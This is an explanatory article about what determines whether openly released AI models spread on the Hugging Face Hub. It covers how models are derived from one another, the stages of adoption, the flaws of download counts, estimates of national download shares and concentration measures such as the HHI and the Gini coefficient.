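# What determines whether openly released AI models spread and get built upon

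## What does it mean for a released AI model to spread?

Some companies keep their AI models on their own computers and sell access over the internet. Others publish the model itself, so anyone can download, run and change it. Most of this publishing happens on one website, the Hugging Face Model Hub (the Hub). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the main global platform for sharing such models since 2019. By August 2026 the Hub held about 2.96 million public models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of Hugging Face's own mid-year report.

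Most openly released models attract few users or none, but a handful are used to build thousands of others. The largest such family is currently Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models built on Qwen, according to the mid-year report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in Fortune (2026) the same week. Both figures may be right, because the total depends heavily on which models are counted. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.

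### What a developer releases

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and turns the result into an output. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start close to random, and training gradually adjusts them until the outputs fit the training examples. "Parameters" is a slightly broader term, but people mostly use the two interchangeably, so "a 7-billion-parameter model" means a file of about 7 billion numbers.

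An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and however little the developer discloses about the training. An open-source model must meet stricter requirements. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the result. Few releases meet this definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed in trials, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and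 found none that came with the data recipe.

People disagree about what a developer must release for a model to count as open source. Some developers think the weights and the code for further training should be enough, because practitioners use these to modify a model and hardly anyone retrains one from scratch. Others want all the training data released. The Open Source Initiative takes a middle position. It wants a detailed account of the data, but thinks that requiring every file would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing data. The first group has a point about how models spread. The usual ways of adapting a model start from the weights, so a model can spread widely even if its developer doesn't disclose the data. The trend in downloads is at least consistent with this. Longpre and colleagues found that the share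 of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

A release on the Hub is a repository, which is a folder whose changes are recorded by Git, the system programmers use to track changes in code. Hugging Face lets users request a specific past version. A small and very popular example is sentence-transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, which makes the model useful for search. Its makers publish it under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows nearly any use, including commercial use.

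According to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026), a repository typically contains a README file, a configuration file with the model's dimensions and settings, tokenizer files for splitting text into pieces the model can process, and the weights. The README doubles as the model card, the public description of the model. It begins with a block of labels for details such as the task, language and licence. The base_model label names the model that this one was derived from. Publishers fill in this label themselves, and the Hub uses it to build its family trees, so a model may be missing from its tree if the publisher leaves the label blank.

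The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is tiny by current standards. Mixpeek, a company that offers it in its search product, lists it at 22.7 million parameters and 91 megabytes on disk, or about four bytes per parameter.

A repository is still not a working program. As jifengwu2k points out, the configuration file does not fully define the computation, and the names of the weight blocks are only conventions until code interprets them. That code usually comes from a framework, a software library for building, training and running neural networks. The best known is PyTorch. A framework holds no trained knowledge of its own. Programmers can repair it by editing lines of code, and outsiders can send in corrections, but nobody repairs a billion weights by hand. Findings about how software projects succeed or fail may therefore apply only partly to models.

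### Making one model from another

A base model is the model someone starts from, and a derivative is what they make from it. The four common ways to make a derivative differ considerably in cost.

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on new data. It repeats the original training procedure, showing the network an example, measuring the error and slightly adjusting the weights to reduce it. Because it starts from weights that already work, it needs far less data and computing than training from scratch. The result is a complete new set of weights, as large as the old one. The small search model was made this way from a more general language model. *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* by sox90, apparently a copy of the model's repository, reproduces the training table, which adds up to 1.17 billion examples, including pairs of duplicate questions from Stack Exchange.

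An adapter is a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of a model has a square grid of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and trains two much smaller grids, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the adapted layer computes with W + BA. B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W, so the file is small and training needs much less memory. An adapter is useless without its base model. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, hobbyists built libraries of artistic styles for it, many of them as adapters, as Longpre and colleagues describe.

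Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. The model needs less memory and usually runs faster, but it loses accuracy as the number of bits falls. Developers can do this themselves. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K3 to tolerate four-bit weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 5.6 terabytes at sixteen bits each and 1.4 at four. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parts keep more bits. More often, intermediaries do the quantizing, repackaging other people's models to make them easier to run. Many of them use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. The AI Wire reports that of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the Hub, Qwen's own team published 54.

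Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. The simplest method averages the weights at each position in the parent models, which requires no training data and little computing. It tends to work when the parents are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, because weights at the same position still have roughly the same function. Merging also complicates lineage, the chain or tree linking a base model to its derivatives, since a merged model has more than one parent. Among the most-downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues labelled by hand, merges fell from 3.8% of downloads in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025.

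### Five steps, and where releases stop

Spread, or uptake, covers several things that people other than the maker may do with a release. They first have to find the model and run it, which means loading the weights and getting outputs. Some then adapt it by one of the four methods above. Developers may build the original or an adapted version into a product. People may also come to depend on the model, so that they would have to redo work if it disappeared or was no longer updated to work with the software around it.

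Adopters can skip some of these steps. A company can skip the third by putting an unaltered model into a product. People who use hosted inference, where a provider runs the model on its own machines and sells access over the internet, never download anything. Still, each step requires something the previous one did not, and a release can stall at any of them.

Other software has come to depend on the small search model. The AI Wire reports that the Hub served it 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 5,156 likes. Hugging Face warns that automated systems inflate the totals for small models, so this is far from a count of people, but it suggests that many programs fetch the model routinely. Search services become dependent on such a model because they store its list of numbers for every document they cover. Lists from two different models are not comparable, so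 switching means processing the whole collection again.

The copy that sox90 uploaded had 18 downloads in a month, and nsense's conversion of the same model to another file format, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2-onnx*, had 6. Neither got far past the first step. How well the model works can hardly be the reason, since all three repositories offer essentially the same weights. Few people had reason to look for the copies. According to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, most users discover models through social media, chat channels and newsletters, and visits and likes push a model up the Hub's trending list, which brings more visits.

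Kimi K3 had the opposite problem. People who follow the field knew about it as soon as Moonshot released the weights in July 2026, but it is hard to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. About 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time, but the machine must still hold all of them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised chips that run AI models), according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. The deployment recipes in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* guide call for 32 or 16 of its data-centre chips per running copy, depending on the type. The engineers who maintain vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, also had to get K3's new attention design and its four-bit weights working together before the release, according to vLLM's *Kimi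 K3 Is Here* (2026).

So almost no one can take K3 past the first step, if the second means running the model oneself. People could still use it through hosting companies. On the day the weights came out, the programmer Willison (2026) found in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Fine-tuning a model this large needs hardware on a similar scale, so only a few well-equipped groups can take the third step. The licence restricts the fourth step, because a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months.

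Other released models are used in products. Hugging Face notes that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, built the model options of its Tinker service entirely on open weights. Many more models don't quite reach production. In a Mozilla survey, developers took open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

People use both downloads and forks as signs of uptake. A download is a computer fetching files, and it leaves only a higher count, which is unreliable for reasons that belong in a discussion of measurement. A fork is a public copy of a project under a new owner, who can develop it separately from the original. The term comes from software, and forks are common on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The Hub's nearest equivalent is a duplicate repository, such as the one that holds a copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5 Deployment Guide* with the label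 "Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5". A fork shows that somebody wanted a copy under their own control, but not that they ran it. A fork with unchanged weights is also not a derivative.

### What might carry a release onward

Several factors may determine whether a release moves from one step to the next. Computing needs may limit who can run a model at all. Good documentation may help people find it, judge it and get it working. A licence, or a form to fill in before downloading, may put off people who would have built on it. Users may simply move to whichever model performs best. Tool support may matter more, if people take what their existing software already loads. Habit and community could then keep them there, since tutorials, adapters and people willing to help gather around popular models. Steady maintenance may determine whether anyone is willing to depend on a release. These explanations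 overlap, and they are hard to tell apart in download data because a large company with a strong model tends to have most of these advantages at once.

Whether spread matters to someone judging the risk of a release depends partly on how many users the harm requires. Assessors are usually concerned with marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If the harm needs many users, as large-scale, cheap fraud might, the chance that a release stalls at the second step is a reason to worry less. If one capable group is enough, the number of other people who downloaded the model matters very little. Developers also cannot recall weights once others hold copies, so a model that hardly anyone can run in the month of its release may become easy to run later, as hardware gets cheaper and intermediaries compress the model.

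## How is uptake measured, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Once an open-weight model is on someone else's machine, neither its developer nor the Hub can tell whether that person ran it once, built a product on it or forgot about it. Researchers therefore rely on server records of file requests, likes, labels that name a base model, and the text that hosting companies generate for their customers. Most published claims about which models are leading rest on the file requests, known as downloads.

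### What the Hub counts as a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the Hub picks one or a few "query files" in each repository and counts a download each time a computer requests one. For most models the query file is config.json, a small settings file. Developers often split a large model's weights across dozens of files, so if the Hub counted every file, one person fetching the model once would add dozens of downloads.

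The Hub counts two kinds of request as downloads. GET requests fetch a file, and HEAD requests fetch only details about it, such as its size. A program that already has a model can send a HEAD request to check whether its copy is current, and the Hub counts this as a download even though no weights are transferred. The total is therefore closer to a count of software requests than to a count of people who obtained the model.

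The counting rule also varies with the software a model is made for. Each GGUF file counts as a download, so copying a whole repository of ten compressed versions adds ten downloads, though most people take only one file. Models for diffusers, a library for image generators, have their own filter. Downloads of models in formats the Hub doesn't recognise can go uncounted. In a forum thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that downloads made directly or through Hugging Face's Python tool had not registered. The publisher then added a dummy config.yaml, and requests for that file were counted.

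According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the Hub counts everything fetched from one IP address within five minutes as a single dataset download. It does not do this for models. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that download figures are not deduplicated by user. Hugging Face offers logs of individual requests only as a paid extra, to organisations studying their own repositories, so an outsider comparing two companies' models sees only the totals.

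### What pushes the count up and down

Much of the download traffic comes from software testing. Large software projects usually run their tests automatically every time somebody changes the code, often on a fresh machine with nothing stored on it. If a test needs a language model, each fresh machine has to download it again. A project that ran its tests this way 200 times a day would add about 6,000 downloads a month to that model's count.

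The standard example of a model whose download count is inflated by software testing is OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta released in 2022. It loads quickly and is useful today mainly for checking that software works. Longpre and colleagues found that the automated tests of the model-serving program vLLM routinely download it, although hardly anyone uses it. They think software of this kind explains why models from before 2023 still account for a disproportionate share of the Hub's raw downloads. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) suggest that small models with an unusual design may gain even more downloads, because testers use one small model to represent every model with the same design.

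Some inflation may be deliberate. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, mention people who download a model repeatedly to raise its count, because the count is used as a measure of performance. Other totals are hard to believe. A user called llama-anon asked whether the counter was faulty after one model showed 758 million downloads in a month, or about 290 a second.

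Other things push the download count down, and they matter most for serious use. If a bank copies a model to its own servers and gives it to 50,000 staff, the Hub may record one download. Cloud companies also keep their own copies. The Hub's totals also exclude downloads of the same weights from other sites, such as ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart to the Hub. A careless engineering team that downloads the model every time a program restarts will look like a heavier user than a careful team that stores it once.

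### Counting users instead of requests

Longpre and colleagues tried to remove the worst distortions in download counts. Four of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and the team had internal records that outsiders don't see. They applied three filters to the weekly downloads of every model from June 2020 to August 2025.

They counted at most one download per user per day, so a test server that fetches the same model hundreds of times in a day counts only once. They dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads because they judged that hardly anyone but the developer had used them. The remaining 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. For most of their rankings, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

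Even with the daily limit, the download count doesn't quite measure people, because a program that loads a model every day still counts 365 times a year. It is also hard to identify users who download without logging in. *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post by yjernite on Hugging Face's page for researchers, lists rented machines with changing internet addresses and people using VPNs, which hide one address behind another, among the things that distort the count. A company that starts a thousand such rented machines could look like many users.

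The one-year window is the more debatable choice. Longpre and colleagues argue that a better or cheaper model usually appears within a year, so most of the later traffic comes from software that nobody has updated. That seems right for OPT-125M but wrong for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small search model, which search services still depend on several years after its release. The window excludes all of that model's traffic. It measures how quickly people take up new releases and captures little of what they depend on. It also favors developers who publish often, since each release starts a new one-year count.

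To answer questions that the Hub's own labels could not, the team took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and paid trained annotators to record each model's size, design, training data and ancestry. This sample contains 2,875 different models and accounts for 49.6% of all downloads. The team's finding that fewer downloads now go to models with disclosed training data comes from this sample, so it describes popular models and may not hold for the rest of the Hub.

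Download shares also depend on whether a derivative is credited to the person who uploaded it or to the developer of the base model. Longpre and colleagues call the second rule recursive attribution. A compressed copy of Qwen uploaded by an intermediary counts for the intermediary under the first rule and for Alibaba under the second. Neither rule is wrong, but the choice can change a country's share by a lot.

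### China's share of downloads

The share of Hub traffic going to Chinese models is probably the most quoted statistic in this field, and published estimates for roughly the same period range from 17% to 44%.

China's 17.1% share comes from Longpre and colleagues, who counted downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 of models created in that period, with one download per user per day. The study credits each download to whoever uploaded the file, so the LM Studio community, a group that repackages other people's models, leads its ranking of developers with 16.4%. Many models of Chinese origin must therefore be counted in other categories. Unaffiliated users had 33.8% of downloads, international or online groups 23.8%, and the United States 15.8%.

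The figure of about 44% comes from the public dashboard that accompanies the same paper. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces the table, which gives China 2.7 billion downloads (44.2%) and the United States 1.7 billion (27.9%). The table covers 2025 downloads of models in their first year. The dashboard uses the Hub's public data, so it counts repeat downloads. Praas and colleagues, who got "over 45%" from the same dashboard, explain this. The Decoder's article doesn't, and puts the 44% beside a statement that DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14%. The 14% comes from the deduplicated count, so reading the two numbers together would imply that other Chinese developers took 30% of downloads, which neither dataset supports.

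The two figures cover slightly different dates, and China's share was rising, so part of the gap is real growth. Repeat downloads seem to account for more of it. The dashboard's 2025 table adds up to about 6.1 billion downloads, almost three times the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted across five years and models of all ages. As Praas and colleagues point out, people who run models in LM Studio download each file once, so their choices barely affect the totals when other people's servers download small Qwen models all day.

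The 41% figure for China's share of downloads comes from Hugging Face's spring 2026 review. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. Hugging Face did not say whether it limited the count to models of a certain age or how it handled repeat downloads. According to the same review, developers with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads over four years, yet the Chinese and American shares leave only 22.5% for everyone else. The count probably leaves out many of those developers or credits downloads of their models to the country of the base model.

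China's share is higher still in Lambert and Brand's data, which cover about 1,500 of the main language models released since ChatGPT and leave out image generators and models that turn sentences into lists of numbers. By March 2026, they had counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American models and 163 million of European models, so China had about 56% of the combined total.

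| China | United States | Downloads made | Models counted | Repeat downloads | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | 15.8% | August 2024 to August 2025 | Created in that year, at least 200 downloads | One per user per day | Longpre and colleagues |
| 41% | 36.5% | February 2025 to February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Hugging Face, daily.dev |
| 44.2% | 27.9% | 2025 | In their first year | All counted | The Decoder |
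| 56% | 36% | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models from three regions | All counted, with spikes removed until July 2025 | Lambert and Brand |

China is ahead of the United States in all four rows, so it seems safe to say that it leads. The size of the lead is less certain, because China has 8% more downloads in the first row and nearly 60% more in the last two.

Developers' rankings can reverse depending on how downloads are counted. In the deduplicated count, DeepSeek took 9.6% of the year's downloads and Qwen 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen reached 325 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek had 128 million four months later. DeepSeek is known for very large models, which few people load into a test server. Qwen publishes many small ones, which suit both test servers and people with ordinary computers, and the raw count can't separate the two uses.

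Lambert and Brand's series also changes method partway through. Hugging Face supplied the figures up to 10 July 2025, and Lambert and Brand removed sudden spikes from them. They treated a day's count as an outlier if it fell outside the middle half of the model's daily counts by more than 2.5 times the width of that middle half. From August 2025 they used their own daily readings of the Hub's totals, which they did not filter. Their Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025, and nearly all of the 428-million lead it had built by March 2026 came after the filtering stopped. The Chinese lead also appears in their other data, so the change in method can't have created it, but it may have made the lead look larger.

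### Comparing a model with its peers

Small models draw more downloads than large ones for reasons that have little to do with merit. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely collects 10 to 50 times as many as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and more often sits in automated tests. An older model has also had more time to collect them. Their answer is the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, which compares a model with successful models of similar size at the same age:

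RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C10(b, t)

Here D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m has collected t days after release, and b is the model's size class, one of seven ranging from under 1 billion to over 250 billion parameters. C10(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count among leading models of that class when they were t days old. Lambert and Brand compute this cutoff at 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 180 and 365 days.

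Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in early 2026, had 166,000 downloads after seven days. The seven-day cutoff for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters is about 24,000. Dividing the two gives a score of 6.9, and Lambert and Brand report 6.97 from the unrounded numbers. By day 30 the model's downloads had grown more than fourteenfold to 2.4 million, but the cutoff had grown about twentyfold to 500,000, so the score fell to 4.8.

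The score compares a model's downloads with the tenth-highest count in its size class, because a few models have so many downloads that an average would be useless. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, a single very popular model can pull the mean to around ten times the median. A score of 1 means that a model is keeping pace with the tenth most downloaded model of its size. This is a high bar, so a model that scores 0.5 can still have many users.

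Dividing by peers removes some of the noise. If test servers inflate every small model's downloads by the same factor, the factor cancels. It doesn't cancel when the tests use one particular model, as they do with OPT-125M. The Hub's growth should also make a new model score above an equally appealing old one. The downloads that Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, and many of the models behind the cutoffs came out earlier, when there was less traffic. Lambert and Brand refresh the reference list every quarter, which helps as newer models enter it.

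Lambert and Brand measure derivatives by counting repositories whose base_model label points to one of their tracked models. They require more than five lifetime downloads and exclude conversions to formats such as GGUF, which would otherwise inflate the total. Some spam was still counted in June 2024. Blank or incorrect labels also cause errors in the count.

### Likes and hosted use

Likes on a model's page avoid some of these problems, because test servers don't normally generate them. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 66,909 models by total likes and by downloads in the past 30 days. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.36, where 1 means the models are in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Squaring the correlation shows that a model's rank in likes accounts for about 13% of the variation in its rank in downloads.

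Likes and downloads disagree partly because they cover different periods. Likes accumulate over a model's whole life, while the download figure covers one month, so a model that was famous two years ago keeps its likes after its users have left. The sample matters too. Wu and colleagues began with 2.67 million repositories and removed those that were less than 180 days old, were smaller than 300 mebibytes or had fewer than two likes. The likes filter, applied last, removed 93% of the remaining models. Correlations tend to shrink when a sample leaves out one end of the range, so likes and downloads might agree better across the whole Hub, but mostly because so many models have neither.

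Likes mostly record attention around a launch. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, collected nearly 19,000 likes in its first three months, more than 13,000 of them in the first month, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn review. The small search model, by contrast, has an enormous download count but few likes, because few people get excited about a component inside a search engine.

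OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, comes closer to measuring use. It records tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and customers are unlikely to pay for these by accident. But Longpre and colleagues decided against relying on it, arguing that its customers and choice of models are limited and that its figures lean toward models unavailable from other providers. A company that already gets a model from its usual cloud supplier doesn't need a marketplace. Token counts also measure the amount of work rather than the number of users, so one firm running a coding agent around the clock may outweigh thousands of people asking occasional questions.

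Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's data but got only the top ten open models for each month, which makes the results jumpy. Meta's share fell from 37.4% of tokens in January 2025 to zero by August because none of its models made the top ten, though some people may still have been using Llama. Meta still accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27.2% of tokens within about a month of its release, with no comparable rise in Hub downloads.

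They conclude that all the available usage data correlate strongly with Hub downloads and show the same trends. This holds for countries, as Chinese models took about 70% of both OpenRouter tokens and new derivatives by early 2026. But their own figures for Xiaomi and Meta suggest that it doesn't hold for individual developers. Downloads and tokens may therefore give different pictures of whether a particular release has users, so it helps to check both.

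### When the counter changes

All-time download totals on the Hugging Face Hub should only rise, but they can fall. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) is a June 2026 post on Hugging Face's forum by someone who had been recording the totals every day. Between 8 and 13 June, the total for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, a loss of 8.6%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4%. Another forum user listed possible causes, including the removal of bots, a change in the query files and a bug, and concluded that nobody outside the company could tell which it was. A Hugging Face staff member replied that it was a known issue and that the team was working on it.

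A larger break came in October 2026, when people who follow the Hub noticed that download rates for many top models had fallen by about 30%. They disagreed about the cause. Downloads can fall because users change what they do, or because the software that generates and counts downloads changes. If the Hub starts filtering out more bots, or a popular library starts checking its stored copies less often, downloads drop for thousands of models at once even though nobody has stopped using them. The breadth of the October fall makes a software change more likely, since users of rival models have no obvious reason to leave together. It isn't proof, because a few large companies could also have begun storing models on their own servers at about the same time, which would cut downloads without cutting use.

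Because the rate can move by 30% in a short time for disputed reasons, a 20% rise for one model from September to November is weak evidence that its use grew. Comparing two similar models in the same month is safer, because a change in the counter should affect both. Differences of ten or a hundred times between such models are too large for this kind of error to explain, unless automated tests favour one of them.

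AI agents have recently made repository counts harder to interpret. In September 2026, client programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub, according to 凤凰网. The Hub gained about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year, or about 200,000 a month, so a seventh would be roughly 28,000 a month. Many of these agents were presumably doing what a person had asked, and a model that an agent uploads can be as useful as any other. But uploading used to take some human effort, so the number of derivatives gave some indication of how many people cared enough to make one. An agent that trains and uploads ten variants of a model overnight adds as many derivatives to the base model's count as ten developers who upload one each.

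## How many releases are ever used, and for how long?

Most models on the Hugging Face Hub are rarely downloaded. According to The AI Wire's digest of Hugging Face's mid-year report for 2026, 85.6% of public models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000 of the Hub's 2.96 million, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

Two hundred downloads is a low threshold, since a test server that fetches a model once a day would reach it in seven months. Many of the models below it were probably never meant for anyone else, because people also use the Hub to store coursework, failed experiments and intermediate versions from training. Among releases that somebody hoped others would adopt, the share below 200 downloads is probably lower than 85.6%. The newness of many models explains little of that figure. The Hub gained about 530,000 models in the first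 seven months of the year, and even if all of them had fewer than 200 downloads, about 82% of the older ones would too.

Hugging Face's spring review gives a very different figure, with only about half of models below 200 downloads. Growth can't explain the gap, because the summer figure leaves about 426,000 models above 200 downloads, half the 851,000 that Longpre and colleagues counted a year earlier, and lifetime totals don't normally fall. The two counts probably cover different download requests. The most-downloaded repositories in Longpre and colleagues' data include "misc" and "fav_models", which look like collections of loose files, and the Hub's public counter can miss repositories that lack a standard settings file.

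The spring review also attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most-downloaded models. This looks like a misreading, because in Longpre and colleagues' paper 49.6% is the combined share of all 2,875 models in the hand-labelled sample.

### Two ways to put a number on concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares. If three models have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, the HHI is

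0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

A monopoly scores 1, and three equal models would score 0.33. Because the index squares each model's share of downloads, it mostly reflects the most downloaded models. A model with half the downloads adds 0.25, while a hundred models with 0.5% each add only 0.0025 in total.

The Gini coefficient measures how far the whole distribution is from equal shares. Rank n models from least to most downloaded and call the share of the i-th model sᵢ. Then

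G = (2/n) × Σ i·sᵢ − (n + 1)/n.

For the same three models, the Gini coefficient is (2/3) × (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.5) − 4/3 = 0.20. A value of 0 means equal shares, and a value near 1 means that one model has nearly everything.

Adding 97 models that nobody downloads leaves the HHI at 0.38 but raises the Gini coefficient to 0.98. A Gini coefficient for the Hub therefore depends heavily on how many unused models the sample includes. The mid-year figures imply a value of at least 0.977 for the whole Hub (0.992 minus 0.015, and any inequality within the top 1.5% or among the rest pushes it higher). Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports a lower value, about 0.78, for a sample of the 3,000 models with the most downloads in the 30 days to 9 July 2026.

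Most models have almost no users. In Friedman's sample, the top ten models had 24.8% of downloads, the top 100 had 53.4% and the top 500 had 79.1%. The leader was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small search model, with 9.1%. The HHI can't exceed the largest single share, so here it is at most 0.091, far below the value of 1 for a monopoly.

Downloads are more concentrated among developers than among models, because one developer can publish hundreds of models. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a post on Hugging Face's site, found that 50 organisations and individuals accounted for 80.22% of the Hub's downloads.

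### Falling, then rising again

Longpre and colleagues tracked both indices from 2020 to 2025 and divided those years into three periods. They calculated market shares over time using the one-year window and recursive attribution, so the shares reflect competition among new releases.

Until late 2022, the American companies Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the hundred largest developers had over 90%. Most downloads were of small models that classify text or turn it into lists of numbers. In early 2021 the HHI was about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. (The paper gives the two values in the opposite order, but a developer HHI of 0.6 would require one developer to have at least 60% of all downloads.) American merger guidelines treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

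After Stable Diffusion came out, hobbyists began adapting it. Diffusion networks, the type it belongs to, rose from under 1% of downloads to about 20%. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. Among the most popular models, the share uploaded by companies fell from 69.2% in the period up to 2022 to 44.9% in 2023, while the share from unaffiliated users doubled to 34%.

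Longpre and colleagues link the fall in concentration to Stable Diffusion, and the timing mostly fits, although the indices fell most steeply in early 2024, more than a year after its release. By then Meta, Mistral and others had published open language models that people could also adapt, which would have spread downloads among more developers too. A single case isn't enough to tell how much Stable Diffusion and the language models each contributed.

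Concentration rose again in 2025 for models, developers and countries. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek and Qwen, though their combined 14% of recent downloads is small by the standards of 2021. The HHI sums squared shares, and these two developers add about 0.011 to it, less than the 0.027 from the LM Studio community's repackaged models. So some of the measured concentration reflects whose copies people download, and downloads may be spread more widely across the original developers.

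Among language models alone, downloads seem to have become more concentrated into 2026. Lambert and Brand counted 87.5 million downloads of Qwen models in December 2025, against 61.3 million for eight other leading developers combined. In February 2026 the figures were 153.6 million and 71.2 million. Qwen's share of the group therefore rose from 59% to 68%, which implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at least 0.47 for the nine developers. Actual use is probably less concentrated, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that February and the raw counts include downloads by test servers, which favour small Qwen models.

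### The first three months

Even releases that specialists consider notable can differ widely in early downloads. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of open-weight models, lists two large models released on 4 September 2026. About a week later, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai had 410,100 downloads and K2-Horizon-375B from the developer IFM had 1,200.

Many downloads in a model's first week don't guarantee that it will still be downloaded heavily in its third month. Lambert and Brand published cumulative downloads for several large models at fixed ages, along with the models' RAM scores, which compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of its size at the same age. The daily averages below are calculated from the differences between successive totals.

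| Model | RAM, day 7 | RAM, day 90 | Downloads by day 7 | Downloads by day 90 | Daily average, week 1 | Daily average, days 61–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.16 | 0.78 | 93,000 | 372,000 | 13,000 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.64 | 9.55 | 100,000 | 10.4 million | 14,000 | 160,000 |
| GLM-5 | 5.93 | 7.43 | 362,000 | 8.1 million | 52,000 | 50,000 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.19 | 21.68 | 429,000 | 10.3 million | 61,000 | 127,000 |
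| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 25,000 | 648,000 | 3,600 | 10,300 |

MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same number of downloads in their first week, but by day 90 Kimi K2.5 had 28 times as many. MiniMax M2.1 kept up its pace for a second week, then its daily downloads fell to about a quarter of that rate and kept falling. It seems that many people tried the model and few kept using it. The download figures don't show why, though the usual explanation is a newer model from the same company or a rival.

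Kimi K2.5's growth in downloads is hard to interpret because most of the 160,000 a day were almost certainly requests for the small settings file, from programs checking a copy they already had. The model has about a trillion parameters, so its weights take up at least half a terabyte even at four bits each. If every download had fetched the weights, the Hub would have sent out around 80 petabytes a day. The settings-file requests may well come from real deployments, since a server that runs the model may check for updates each time it restarts. But the number of deployments could be tiny compared with the number of requests.

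A falling RAM score can also be misleading, since the model may still be widely downloaded. DeepSeek OCR, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text from images, fell from 15.45 at day 14 to 2.30 at day 180. Yet it still had about 96,000 downloads a day between days 90 and 180, roughly half its peak rate. Its score fell largely because other small models were catching up. MiniMax M2.1 declined in both RAM score and downloads.

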